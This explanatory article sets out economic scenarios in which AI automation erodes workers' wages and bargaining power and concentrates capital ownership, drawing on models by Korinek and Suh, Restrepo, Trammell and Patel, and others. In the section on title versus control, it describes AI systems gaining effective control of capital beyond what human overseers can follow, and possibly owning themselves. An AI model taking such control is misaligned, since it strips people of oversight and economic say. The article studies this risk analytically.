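# How AI-driven automation could leave people without economic leverage as wealth shifts to AI-owned capital

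## What these scenarios claim and the economics they rest on

Some economists and AI researchers describe a possible future in which artificial intelligence (AI) and robots replace most human work, income shifts from wages to the owners of the machines, and most people lose the means to bargain for a share of it. People now have a fairly strong bargaining position because employers need their labour, governments need the taxes on their pay, and businesses need their custom. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that consumer spending makes up around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, in the United States. In these scenarios, cheap machine labour would remove these needs, perhaps all of them, and influence would shift to whoever holds the capital. Capital here means everything productive except human labour: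 machines, data centres, software and buildings, along with the financial claims on them, such as shares.

The full scenario is a chain of five claims.

1. Machines take over work. AI systems and robots do most or all of the tasks for which employers now pay people, and do them more cheaply.
2. Income moves from wages to capital, since firms now pay the owners of machines where they used to pay staff.
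3. Ownership of capital concentrates in fewer hands.
4. Production stops depending on people as customers, savers and taxpayers. Firms sell to one another and to a few rich buyers, they finance new machines out of profits, and governments live on revenue from capital.
5. AI systems come to hold or control capital, so that human owners lose their position too.

A chain of claims this long can be less likely than it sounds. Someone who gave each claim a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones had come true, would give the whole chain about a 17% chance. But some claims depend less than others on the ones before them. For example, AI systems could come to control capital that a whole population owned in equal shares, so human owners could lose their position even if ownership never became concentrated.

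These scenarios also differ in who loses. In the workers-only version, people who live by wages lose ground, while anyone with enough shares or property does well, possibly including a nurse with a good pension fund. *The benevolence of the butcher*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a few-owners version in which some 10,000 people have exclusive access to human-level AI and robots, trade the goods their machines make among themselves, and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, has a similar division in mind when he asks who will control the people who control the AI, although he presents his scenario as an unlikely extreme. Kulveit and colleagues go on to describe an all-people version, in which power passes to AI systems and even owners like those 10,000 lose out.

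Each of these versions needs its own evidence. A fall in workers' share of national income fits the workers-only version, but the figure would be the same whether pension funds or a few billionaires owned the machines. Statistics on concentrated wealth bear on the few-owners version, but they give no reason to think that the billionaires will in turn lose their wealth to software.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of economic disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people keep or even gain wealth while their share of economic influence shrinks. A society could go through this with rising incomes and barely notice. Under absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

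### Where the idea comes from

A comparison with horses still frames the debate. Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, expected workers' role in production to shrink as that of farm horses had before tractors replaced them all. Four years earlier, Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, had drawn on the same history but added that people, unlike horses, can reason and vote. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, applied the question to AI and concluded that even if machines came to dominate human labour, taxation could under plausible conditions compensate the losers. In 2025, Carvalho wrote about the breakdown of mutual dependence between classes, Kulveit and colleagues about the loss of human influence as a whole, and the economist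 Pascual Restrepo about wages once machines can do all the work that growth requires. The "intelligence curse", a term from the same year, refers to the argument that states and firms will neglect people whose work they no longer need. At the end of December, Trammell and Patel (2025) wrote in *Capital in the 22nd Century* about why capital would accumulate in the hands of the most patient investors.

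### What gives a worker leverage

Economic leverage is the ability to get better terms by threatening to withhold something others need, such as work, spending, savings or taxes. The more the other side would lose by going without it, the greater the leverage.

Suppose a dispatcher at a haulage firm earns $60,000 a year and her work brings the firm $90,000. If she alone threatens to leave, she cannot get more than the cost of a replacement, say $65,000 including advertising the post and training somebody. If all the dispatchers strike together and the firm can find no others, it stands to lose $90,000 for each of them, so their union can bargain for anything up to that sum. If software can do the whole job for $12,000 a year, the firm still needs its lorries directed as much as before, but a strike costs it only $12,000 per dispatcher, and no union can win more than that.

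Bargaining cannot raise pay above $12,000, though contracts or labour law may keep it higher for a time. This ceiling applies only if the software can do the whole job. If it handles nine tenths of dispatching and the last tenth needs a trained person, that person can still stop the lorries and may have more bargaining power than before. Workers' leverage therefore depends heavily on whether machines take over most of what people do or all of it.

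The same reasoning applies to other things people can withhold, such as their spending and savings. A boycott hurts a company that has no other buyers. Savers can insist on a decent return only while firms need their money to build things.

### Wages, returns and the labour share

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work, including benefits, and the capital share is the rest. Some of the capital share never reaches investors. In Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* (2026), M. Ray Perryman cites an estimate that nearly 17 cents of every dollar of gross income in the United States covers the wearing-out of equipment, and he puts taxes such as sales and corporate income tax at about another 10 cents. The capital share also includes some pay for work. The economist Elise Gould points out in Hindustan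 Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* (2026) that many partners in law firms and hedge funds take their earnings as business profit, and the official statistics record them that way.

The marginal product of a worker or machine is the extra output from adding one more. In a competitive market, it determines the worker's wage and the machine's rental price, because firms keep hiring until the last worker or machine adds just as much as it costs. Productivity usually means average output per worker instead, and Leontief used the example of horses to show that the two measures can move in opposite directions. As tractors replaced horses, the harvest per remaining horse rose steadily, even though an extra horse was worth less and less to the farmer. Rising output per worker therefore doesn't prove that employers need workers more.

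Capital and labour are gross complements if accumulating capital raises the labour share, and gross substitutes if it lowers that share. Trammell and Patel explain complements with hammers: a third hammer adds little when a person has two hands, so as hammers multiply, each one earns less and the hands that can use them earn more. They also describe a desert whose oases belong to a few people. One owner who digs a new oasis gains, but if all of them dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water collapses and the owners as a group earn less than before. With substitutes, this collapse doesn't happen, because every additional machine is useful even if nobody is there to operate it.

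Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily capital replaces labour. If wages rise by 1% relative to the rental price of capital, and firms respond by using 2% more capital per worker, the elasticity is 2. Above 1 the two inputs are gross substitutes, and below 1 they are gross complements. A standard formula for output, with the number of workers and the technology held fixed, is

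Y = 100 × [0.3 × k^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.7]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is output, k is the amount of capital relative to where it started, and σ is the elasticity. At the start k is 1, output is 100, and owners of capital receive 30 of it. The table shows what follows from doubling the capital. The numbers are an illustration and describe no actual country.

| | Output | Income from capital | Wages | Labour share |
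|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 30 | 70 | 70% |
| Capital doubles, elasticity 0.5 | 118 | 21 | 97 | 82% |
| Capital doubles, elasticity 2 | 126 | 48 | 79 | 62% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the capital leaves its owners with less income. With an elasticity of 2, their income rises substantially, and wages also rise, from 70 to 79, even though the labour share falls. A falling labour share therefore doesn't imply falling wages, though discussions of AI often conflate the two. Some further change is needed to lower wages.

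These scenarios usually involve full automation, in which machines can do all economically valuable work, even if people still do some of it. People might still be paid to play in string quartets, for example. Writers also use the term "artificial labour" for AI capacity that does the work of a worker but that someone can build, own and accumulate like capital. An employer who needs more dispatchers could then buy more computers instead of attracting people from other jobs or waiting for them to train.

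The last claim in the chain requires a distinction between legal title to capital, which is ownership that a court would recognise, and practical control, which is the power to decide what the capital does and where its income goes. The same party usually has both, but a company could hold title to a data centre while an AI system chose its customers, set its prices and reinvested its profits. The directors keep control as long as they can overrule the system and understand enough to know when they should. If they can only approve each proposal as it arrives, the system has control even though the company still holds title. Kulveit and colleagues think close oversight may well fail in this way, because AI labour would be too fast, too large-scale and too complex for people to follow. They also mention the possibility of AI systems that effectively own themselves. "AI-owned capital" can refer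 to either situation, and the two would call for quite different remedies.

### Why earlier automation did not end this way

Machines have eliminated many jobs over the past two centuries, but workers are still needed. Leontief recalled that a million long-distance telephone calls took several thousand switchboard operators in the late 1940s and only a few dozen by 1979. But switchboards could only connect calls, and people who would once have operated them found other work. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that this is the general pattern, with each past wave of automation leaving large areas of work that only people could do. According to figures from Kulveit and colleagues, the labour share of US GDP stayed near 60% for more than a century. A narrower measure that covers only nonfarm business had fallen to 53.0% by the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in a Bureau of Labor Statistics series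 that begins in 1947 (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026).

Much of that stability is explained by machines needing people to run them. As long as they did, more machines made workers scarcer and raised their pay. *The benevolence of the butcher* argues that capital multiplied what a worker could produce, perhaps a thousandfold, but produced nothing without a worker. The French economist Thomas Piketty disagrees, holding that capital has long been an easy substitute for labour. Against him, Trammell and Patel cite, among other evidence, a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robustly that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. On balance, the evidence on this point supports Trammell and Patel.

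Shorter hours absorbed some of the displacement too. According to Leontief, the average working week in US manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, then hardly changed. He concluded in 1979 that further automation was likely to cause involuntary unemployment. That warning was premature at best, since Perryman reports that workers in nonfarm business still received over 64% of output in 2001.

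Carvalho describes the industrial revolution as a cataclysm that destroyed traditional ways of living, and argues that governments built pensions, unemployment insurance and public schooling partly to head off socialist revolution. Workers could win those concessions because employers needed their labour and armies needed soldiers. The steady labour share therefore depended partly on leverage that workers would lose in the AI scenarios, so we can't assume it will continue regardless of what machines can do.

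Carvalho expects AI to be different because industrial machines took over physical tasks and people moved up to cognitive ones, whereas AI competes for the cognitive tasks too. There may be "no more rungs left" for displaced workers to climb. He contrasts his view with that of Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who in their 2023 history of technology expected AI to lower many people's wages without producing a workless society. The disagreement is about whether there will be some important kind of work that machines can't do. If there is, Trammell and Patel accept that demand for the people who can do it would soar, and that the labour share could even rise.

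## What happens to wages when machines can do all the work

Under full automation, there is no work left that only people can do. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Trammell writes that in almost any economic model, full automation greatly raises output and greatly lowers the labour share. Total pay is output multiplied by that share, so it could rise or fall. If the share dropped from 60% to 6% while output grew twentyfold, workers as a group would earn twice as much as before.

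### A smaller share can mean higher pay

With the number of workers allowed to vary, the earlier formula for output becomes

Y = [aK^r + (1−a)L^r]^(1/r)

where K is capital, L is labour, a is the weight on capital (here one third), and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−r). The table starts from equal amounts of capital and labour, where workers receive 67% of output, and shows the result of raising capital per worker a hundredfold while technology stays the same.

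| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Labour share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times the start | 99.5% | 2.2 times the start |
| 2 | 16 times | 17% | 4 times |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 34 times | 2% | No change |

Workers who receive 17% of output earn nearly twice as much as those who receive 99.5%. The 99.5% share comes with an elasticity of 0.5, where output grows by only half and the income of capital's owners shrinks to about 2% of what it was. With perfect substitutes, an extra machine doesn't change what a worker can produce, so her pay stays the same while total output multiplies.

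The wage doesn't fall in any row, and it wouldn't fall at any other elasticity, because in this formula more capital can leave a worker's marginal product unchanged but can't reduce it. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) reaches a similarly mild result with a more elaborate model, in which better AI raises wages unless the elasticity between labour and AI is well above standard estimates. But those estimates come from machines that still needed people at some stage of production. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026, Trammell pointed out that nothing has yet been completely automated. Across the whole supply chain for American computers and electronics, capital receives only about half of the value, and that share has been very stable. Full automation would itself greatly change how easily capital replaces people, so we can learn little about it from past estimates.

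### How wages fall

To get falling wages, let the machines join the workforce. Suppose that

Y = K^(1/3) × (L + A)^(2/3)

where K now means only ordinary capital, such as buildings, lorries and tools, and A is artificial labour, measured by the number of people whose work it could do. A worker's wage then depends on how much ordinary capital there is for each worker, human or artificial. Let A grow from nothing to 26 times the human workforce, so that there are 27 workers where there used to be one.

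If the amount of ordinary capital stays the same, each worker has a twenty-seventh as much to work with, and the human wage falls to a third. Someone earning $60,000 would then earn $20,000, in an economy producing nine times as much as before. If ordinary capital also grows 27-fold, output rises 27-fold and that person still earns $60,000. Human labour receives about 2.5% of output in both cases, so the labour share alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

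In the low-wage case, where K is fixed, the rental price of ordinary capital rises ninefold. That gives everyone who can build a warehouse or a power line a strong reason to do so, and the new capital would tend to raise wages. How long wages stay low therefore depends on how fast people can build. Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), points out that doubling the American railway network would be a monumental undertaking, while the world's supply of computing power routinely doubles every few years. Artificial labour could therefore grow faster than the ordinary capital it works with for a good while.

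Trammell argues that if a robot could do a person's job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity, power companies could charge a lot for that kilowatt-hour, because it would produce a lot of valuable goods. He is responding to the common worry that no one would then pay people a decent wage. Cheap robots do lower pay in an occupation when they replace workers only there. Across the whole economy, though, robots resemble a larger population, which earns about the same wages per person if the amount of equipment grows in proportion.

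He finds two ways this reassurance can fail. One is that something everybody needs, such as land, can't grow along with the robots. The other is that capital may move away from workers. This can happen if firms can use capital either alongside people or in plants that run on machines alone, and capital moves to wherever it earns more. If the machine-only plants become four times as productive, owners withdraw capital from workplaces that employ people until what remains there also earns four times as much. If capital supplies a third of the output in those workplaces, owners withdraw seven eighths of the capital there, and wages halve. Firms would keep buying the few tools that human workers can't do without, but most other investment would go to the machine-only plants. Wages could still rise if the tools that help people improved as quickly as those plants, so wages depend partly on what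 inventors work on.

### The race between automation and capital

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) trace how wages might change over time. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform all the tasks people can. They divide work into very small tasks and rank these by complexity, meaning the computing power a machine needs to do them. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a level of complexity that rises every year. The tasks are complements, so plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another.

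Automation has two opposing effects on wages in this model. It makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the tasks that still need a person, but it also pushes people out of their old tasks and into those that remain, which lowers their value. Wages therefore tend to rise at first and fall later, reaching their lowest point before machines can do everything. Once the share of tasks that machines can do exceeds K/(K+L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, so little human-only work is left that some people have to compete with machines directly, and a unit of labour then earns only what a unit of capital earns. In one example with ten times as much capital as labour, this happens at about 91% of tasks. Wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks and then drop by about 85%, so workers would see little warning in their pay before the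 fall.

More capital pushes the threshold further away, and this gives rise to the race. The usual assumption, which Korinek and Suh trace to the work of Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in 2019, is that machines take over a constant fraction of tasks each year. Capital has to accumulate fast enough to keep the remaining human work scarce. With the values that Korinek and Suh chose for their simulations, capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run. Their formulas then imply that wages grow by 2% a year if machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks annually, and by 18% if they take over 9%. After that, capital can't keep up. At 15%, wages grow by 6% a year in an economy growing by 18%, and above 18% they sink to the level of capital's earnings and stay there. Faster automation is good for workers up to a point and bad for them beyond it. (Nobody should take growth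 of 18% a year as a forecast. It follows from the values they picked.)

Their four main scenarios differ in whether human tasks have a maximum complexity and in how soon machines get there.

| Scenario | Assumption | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | No maximum; machines take over 1% of remaining tasks a year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
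| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start recovering around year 9 |

The 20- and 5-year timelines are inputs to the model, which does not test them. Korinek and Suh took them from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI might arrive in 5 to 20 years.

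What happens to wages depends on whether there is a limit to how complex human work can get. One argument for a limit is that a human brain can do only a finite amount of computation. New kinds of work keep appearing, which suggests there is no limit, but Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs mostly recombine old tasks. For example, a prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI systems, decides what she wants, types a request, reads the answer and judges it, all of which people did long before the job existed. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, raises another problem for the hopeful scenario. If human wages stay high because machines can't yet do some tasks, those wages create a continuing incentive to automate them. Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual path leaves out this incentive because it assumes that wages don't affect the pace of automation. Even if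 human work has no natural limit, the incentive makes an endless supply of well-paid human tasks harder to count on.

The size of the fall in wages is much less certain than the mechanism behind it. Under the starting values in Korinek and Suh's simulation, the wage ends up nearly two thirds below where it began. Trammell objects that a model of today's economy can be extended to full automation in many ways, with arbitrarily different wages at the end. He reports that after discussing it with Korinek, he found no particular justification for the paper's choice. The size of the fall depends on how much capital it takes to replace a person. Korinek and Suh set this at one unit for every task, which is convenient but is not an estimate of the real amount.

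### What it costs to replicate a person

In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) builds his model on that missing quantity. Restrepo is a Yale economist and a member of the economic advisory council of the AI company Anthropic. He assumes that AGI makes it possible to do every kind of work with some finite amount of compute, meaning computing power and the energy and machinery it directs. Compute used for one task is unavailable for others. He also assumes that the world's supply of compute grows without limit.

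He then splits work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, moving goods and maintaining infrastructure, must increase for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed quantity without holding back growth. His examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality and customer support, and he suspects that academic economics belongs here too.

Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work. If only people did logistics while compute multiplied everything else, there would soon be far more goods than people could move, because the number of people is fixed. Logistics would become so valuable that automating it would be worthwhile, however much compute that took. The same happens with every other bottleneck, but some supplementary work may stay with people forever because automating it is never worth the compute.

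Once this has happened, a worker adds as much to output as the compute needed to replace her would, and in a competitive market she earns that amount. If the computers and robots needed to replace a nurse rent for $90,000 a year, she earns $90,000. People doing supplementary work that machines haven't taken over earn less than their replacement cost, because otherwise firms would automate their work too. Replacement cost therefore caps everyone's pay, just as software capped the pay of the haulage firm's dispatchers.

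The ceiling could be high, because compute has many other uses that keep its price up. Dwarkesh Patel noted on the Dwarkesh Podcast that renting an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more in mid-2026 than three years earlier, even though chips had become better and far more plentiful. Better algorithms also don't automatically lower the nurse's pay. If engineers halve the compute needed for every kind of work, each unit of compute produces twice as much, and her pay stays the same. Her pay falls if the compute needed for nursing shrinks faster than the compute needed for other work.

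Labour's share of income still goes to zero. In Restrepo's model, it can't exceed the fraction of total computing power, human and machine, that human workers supply. He puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and all the world's computers at about 10^21. At the low estimate, eight billion people supply about 8 × 10^25 operations per second, so the world's compute would have to grow around 80,000-fold, or a little over 16 doublings, before the limit fell to half. At the high estimate, it would take about 23 doublings. These figures are rough because an AI system might need far less computation than a brain performs to do a person's job, or far more. But compute can grow much faster than the number of people, so the share keeps falling.

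Average wages need not fall when machines can do all the work. Restrepo imagines moving a small cross-section of the workforce to a zone without AGI, where they would produce things the old way and earn their old wages. If those wages were higher than what they earn outside the zone, moving them would raise total output, and a competitive economy would already have done so. Wages outside must therefore be at least as high as the old ones, on average. Some people can still lose badly, since the argument applies only to the average.

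Wages also depend on what limits automation. If the limit is compute, people shift gradually from one task to the next and total pay rises throughout. If firms have spare compute but lack the algorithms, each breakthrough can automate a whole kind of work at once. A worker whose last remaining task is automated this way takes a sudden pay cut, because she loses the extra pay she earned as the only source of something everyone needed.

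Restrepo's title comes from a remark that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that nobody would miss us in his AGI world. Workers in that world could be well paid and still have no leverage. The nurse on $90,000 may be earning more than she ever did, but a hospital facing a nurses' strike would lose nothing by renting the machines instead.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, accept much of this but doubt that workers gain. Their best point is that Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no compute, whereas today's workers already use a great deal of it. If his thought experiment started from today's economy, the people in the separate zone would need to take their computers with them. The guarantee would then fail because the owners of those computers would charge whatever they could now earn elsewhere. Thompson and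 colleagues also cite work by Thompson and David Autor showing that wages have historically fallen when automation took over the most expert part of a job. Moving from partial to full automation could lower many people's wages in the same way.

They raise other doubts too. Minerals and other materials may run short however much compute there is. Shareholders of AI firms might gain enough political power that workers no longer receive their marginal product. Some work, such as professional sport, may be pointless for a machine to do, although this doesn't preserve labour's share of income, because the economy can grow without limit as long as machines can do enough of the other tasks. Full automation may also take a long time to become profitable after it becomes possible. They cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper for decades at many tasks computer vision could already handle,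 even if the cost of automation halved each year.

### Wages below subsistence

Barnett argues that wages could fall below what it costs to stay alive, because some essential inputs, above all land and energy, are fixed in quantity. As people and machines multiply, each worker has less land and energy to work with and adds less to output. This was normal before the Industrial Revolution, when population growth kept pushing wages back down to subsistence. New technology ended that pattern by raising productivity faster than population grew. Barnett expects AI to speed up invention at first, possibly for many years, and wages may well rise during that time. But technology must have physical limits. Productivity growth of only 1% a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When invention slows, scarcity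 would push wages down again.

In the past, starvation set a floor on wages. When pay fell too low, the number of workers shrank, and the shortage pushed pay back up. AI systems would remove that floor if they could do a job on less energy than it takes to feed a person, because employers could keep adding them even after the wage had dropped below the price of food.

Barnett gives this about a 1 in 3 chance of happening within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Both numbers are his own guesses, and none of the article's equations produces a probability. He says they allow for laws protecting human workers and for customers who prefer people.

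Trammell considers the effect of scarce resources on wages weak at present, because only a small share of output goes to pay for them. A worked example suggests that this is right about wages measured in general goods but could be badly wrong about wages measured in food. Suppose land receives 10% of output, ordinary capital 30%, and human and machine labour together 60%, and that capital and the combined workforce each grow 27-fold on the same land. The wage falls by 28%, which a fairly modest improvement in technology would offset. But the rent on land rises more than 19-fold, so an hour's pay rents only a twenty-seventh as much land as before. A worker who spent 1% of her pay on the land that grows her food would now spend 27%. If capital and the workforce grew a hundredfold instead, that land would take all her pay. Better crops or laws that keep farmland for farming would postpone this.

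Korinek and Suh find that scarce resources can stop wages from rising even in their most hopeful scenario, business as usual, in which there is an endless supply of tasks that only people can do. When they give minerals a 10% share, wages peak after about 10 years, and labour loses its scarcity value by year 25. Restrepo is less worried. He argues that AI could help expand supplies of land and energy, and that wages and land rents combined would still rise because people own the land. But the rents would go to landowners, so a tenant with no savings could be worse off even if the total rose.

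A common reply to this relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Its best-known advocate is the economics writer Noah Smith, who discussed the wider question of whether AI will replace or complement human labour in *Dwarkesh and Noah Smith on AGI and the Economy* (Torenberg, Smith and Patel, 2025). A first-rate lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs the secretary, because typing would take time away from her legal work. Similarly, AI systems might be better than people at every task and still leave many tasks to people, as long as there is never enough AI to do them all.

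People can have a comparative advantage in some work even when machines are better at all of it, but that doesn't determine how much they earn. Suppose an AI system can make 100 chairs or draft 100 contracts in a day, while a person can make 10 chairs or draft one contract. The person has the comparative advantage in chairs. If a day of the AI system costs $2,000 because its time is so valuable for contracts, a chair can sell for up to $20 and the person can earn $200 a day. If there are so many AI systems that a day of one costs $20, a chair can't sell for more than 20 cents. The person then earns at most $2 a day, which isn't enough to buy lunch, even though she still has a job and a comparative advantage.

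So Smith's reply depends on AI staying scarce, and firms can build more AI systems. Restrepo makes a related point using trade between countries. When one partner is enormous, it makes both goods for itself and so sets the prices, which the small partner has to accept. If something does keep AI scarce, it may be a shortage of energy or of sites for data centres. Producing food also takes energy and land, so the scarcity that protects people's wages would also raise the price of their food.

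Horses had a comparative advantage too, since there was always some hauling job for which using a horse meant giving up less other work than using a tractor. But a farmer kept a horse only while its work was worth more than its feed and pasture. Tractors lowered the value of that work, and the farmer could use the pasture to grow something to sell. The horse's work was no longer worth its upkeep, and no economic principle guaranteed that it would be. Unlike horses, people can vote, as Leontief pointed out, and they can also own land and shares.

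In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse, possibly to below subsistence, but also to make most people vastly better off, since wages are only one source of income. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in the optimistic part of this forecast. That part holds for people who own investments or whose governments pay them an income. If wages fell below subsistence, anyone else could not earn enough to live on.

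### Work that buyers want a person to do

All of these models treat a worker as a means of getting something done. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, thinks this misses what people will pay for when everything else is cheap. In *What will be scarce?*, he calls this the relational sector, meaning goods and services whose value depends partly on the person who provides them. He compares the coming shift with the one that took 40% of the American workforce off the farms. Food became cheap, people spent the savings on other things, and the jobs followed the spending. In his view, workers differ from horses because nobody cared whether a horse had pulled the cart, but people value these products less when a machine replaces the person.

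Imas has some experimental evidence. According to Fortune (2026), he and Kristof Madarasz found that people would pay roughly twice as much for an identical good after learning that a random group of others could not buy it. In later work with Graelin Mandel, AI involvement greatly reduced this premium. In one of the experiments, which Imas described on the podcast, participants stated what they would pay, with real money at stake, for an art print by either a person or an AI system. They valued the human print much more highly when there was only one copy. With 500 copies, the price of the human print dropped a lot but the price of the AI print didn't change, apparently because buyers already saw the AI print as a commodity.

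These results show that the preference exists but is fragile. A print run of 500 was enough to remove much of the value, and a one-off artwork is about as favourable a case as one could choose. Imas's favourite example is more ordinary. A doctor fills in insurance forms, rings pharmaceutical companies and sees patients. Machines might take over everything except telling patients what is wrong and helping them cope with it, and the job survives if patients would pay extra to hear it from a person. Restrepo doubts that they would insist on a person. He asks whether parents would really keep a sick child from a superhuman system because it "lacks the human touch", when it catches what a human doctor would miss.

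Even if people strongly prefer to be served by other people, workers might still earn only a small share of income. Trammell imagines a Mongolian economist in 1400 who sees that horses, yoghurt and yurts could become plentiful, and predicts that people will soon have enough of them and spend nearly all their money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of other things to buy, and singers' share of spending remained negligible. Trammell expects the same with AI, as new machine-made goods keep appearing for people to want, though he says it could go either way. Imas agrees that if new products come fast enough, labour's share of income goes to zero however much people like being served by other people. Patel adds that money leaves the human sector, because a barista spends part of her pay on goods from automated factories, which don't buy coffee in return.

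One historical example supports Imas. The number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, yet according to Patel, the economist Charles Jones has found that computing's share of the economy has been falling. Making many more machines can lower their price so much that people spend less on them in total.

A relational sector that Trammell would call negligible could maintain present wages if the economy grew enough, though land and anything else in short supply might still become too expensive for workers. Suppose that labour receives 60% of national income at the start, and that 70% of what buyers spend on human services goes to workers as pay, with the rest going on premises and equipment. If output grows tenfold, total pay stays at its old level when these services take about 8.6% of all spending. If they take only 1%, total pay falls by nearly 90%. But if output grows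 a hundredfold, 1% is enough to keep total pay at its old level.

It is less clear who would earn this money. Korinek and Suh found that when workers differ in how easily machines can replace them, a shrinking group of superstars may earn ever higher wages while most people's labour loses nearly all its value. Pay in performance and art already tends to follow this pattern. Nursing and teaching could employ far more workers if people turn out to strongly prefer humans in those jobs. Machines took over the work of American telephone operators between 1920 and 1940. According to research Imas mentioned, the operators found other jobs, but at lower pay, and most were underemployed.

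Korinek and Suh also consider "nostalgic jobs", such as judge and priest, which a society reserves for people even though machines could do them. With enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing even after machines can do every job. That protection would come from law or custom, so it would last only as long as people could defend it politically.

Nobody has measured how much of today's work is relational in Imas's sense. He says economists lack the data and would have to ask customers, service by service, what they would pay to keep a person in each part of the job. Even good answers would cover only the goods and services that exist now. A preference for human workers also creates jobs only when the people who hold it have money to spend, which depends on who owns the machines.

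## How ownership of capital concentrates among people

Trammell and Patel predict that under full automation, ownership of capital would become steadily more unequal until almost everything belonged to the people who were richest when the change came, or to their heirs. They think only heavy redistribution could prevent this. They take most of the argument from Piketty, who they think was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future.

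### Why large fortunes used to limit themselves

Piketty argued in his 2013 book, *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a big war or a spendthrift heir destroys the largest fortunes. Rich people save a larger share of their income. They also earn higher returns, because a large fund can hire better managers and choose from more investments. He found, for example, that American university endowments that started out larger earned higher returns between 1980 and 2010.

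Trammell and Patel accept all this, but point out that concentrated ownership of an asset has little effect on income inequality unless the asset earns a large share of income. Two private firms grow 60 to 80% of America's carrots, with almost no effect on inequality. Capital has historically earned between 20 and 40% of income in developed countries. While capital and labour were gross complements, when rich people all saved more, they drove down their own returns and raised wages, so income inequality from this source corrected itself.

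Piketty thought that capital had replaced labour easily for centuries, which would mean that no such correction ever happened. Many statistical estimates contradict him, and Trammell and Patel also point to what inventors work on. If a firm has a hundred workers and a thousand robots that can do the same job, making the robots 1% more efficient is worth ten times as much as doing the same for the workers. If substitution were easy, inventors would therefore mostly have tried to get more out of machines, but they have mostly tried to save labour. Easy substitution would also have let capital multiply more or less by itself, and each new technology would have permanently raised the growth rate, but the most advanced economies have grown at a roughly steady pace.

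Piketty's own evidence is thin support for a claim about several centuries, because it comes from one ambiguous episode in Britain and France in the middle of the 20th century. Capital was scarce relative to output, so its share of income should have risen if it complemented labour, but the share dipped. Unusually heavy regulation of capital in those years may explain the dip. The economist Matthew Rognlie also argued in 2014 that the anomaly disappears after excluding housing and adjusting for depreciation and the prices of capital goods.

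Full automation would remove the correction by making capital and labour gross substitutes. Someone who saved more would then raise her own income without lowering other owners' incomes much or making workers scarcer.

### The first jump in inequality

Economists usually summarise inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. It equals half the average gap between two randomly chosen people, divided by the average amount per person. In a country where the average income is $50,000, a coefficient of 0.42 means two people picked at random have incomes $42,000 apart, on average.

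Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient for American wealth at 0.75, higher than their figure for incomes before redistribution. (They originally published 0.83, but changed it after the UBS report they had relied on went offline.) About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Ownership of shares in public companies is even more unequal. The richest 1% of households hold 54% of these shares, the next 9% hold 39%, and the poorer half hold 1%. Those figures imply a coefficient of about 0.9 even if everyone within each group holds the same amount, so the true figure is probably well above that. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares.

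Wages are distributed much more equally than wealth, so inequality would jump as wages shrank relative to income from capital, even if nobody changed their behavior. If everyone's wealth had the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Richer and poorer people own different mixes of assets. Around half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in property, mostly their own homes, and a modest house is no use for making robots or running data centres. Most of a home's value comes from an ageing building or from being near other people, rather than from the land itself. The price of a typical American house, $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Trammell and Patel expect both the building and its location to matter less in an automated economy.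 They suggest that income inequality might therefore settle at something like 0.95, though this number is an illustration rather than an estimate.

### What it takes for inequality to keep growing

After this jump, inequality would stay at its new level if everyone paid the same tax rate, avoided sudden losses, saved the same proportion of their income and earned the same return. It would keep growing if some people persistently saved or earned more than others.

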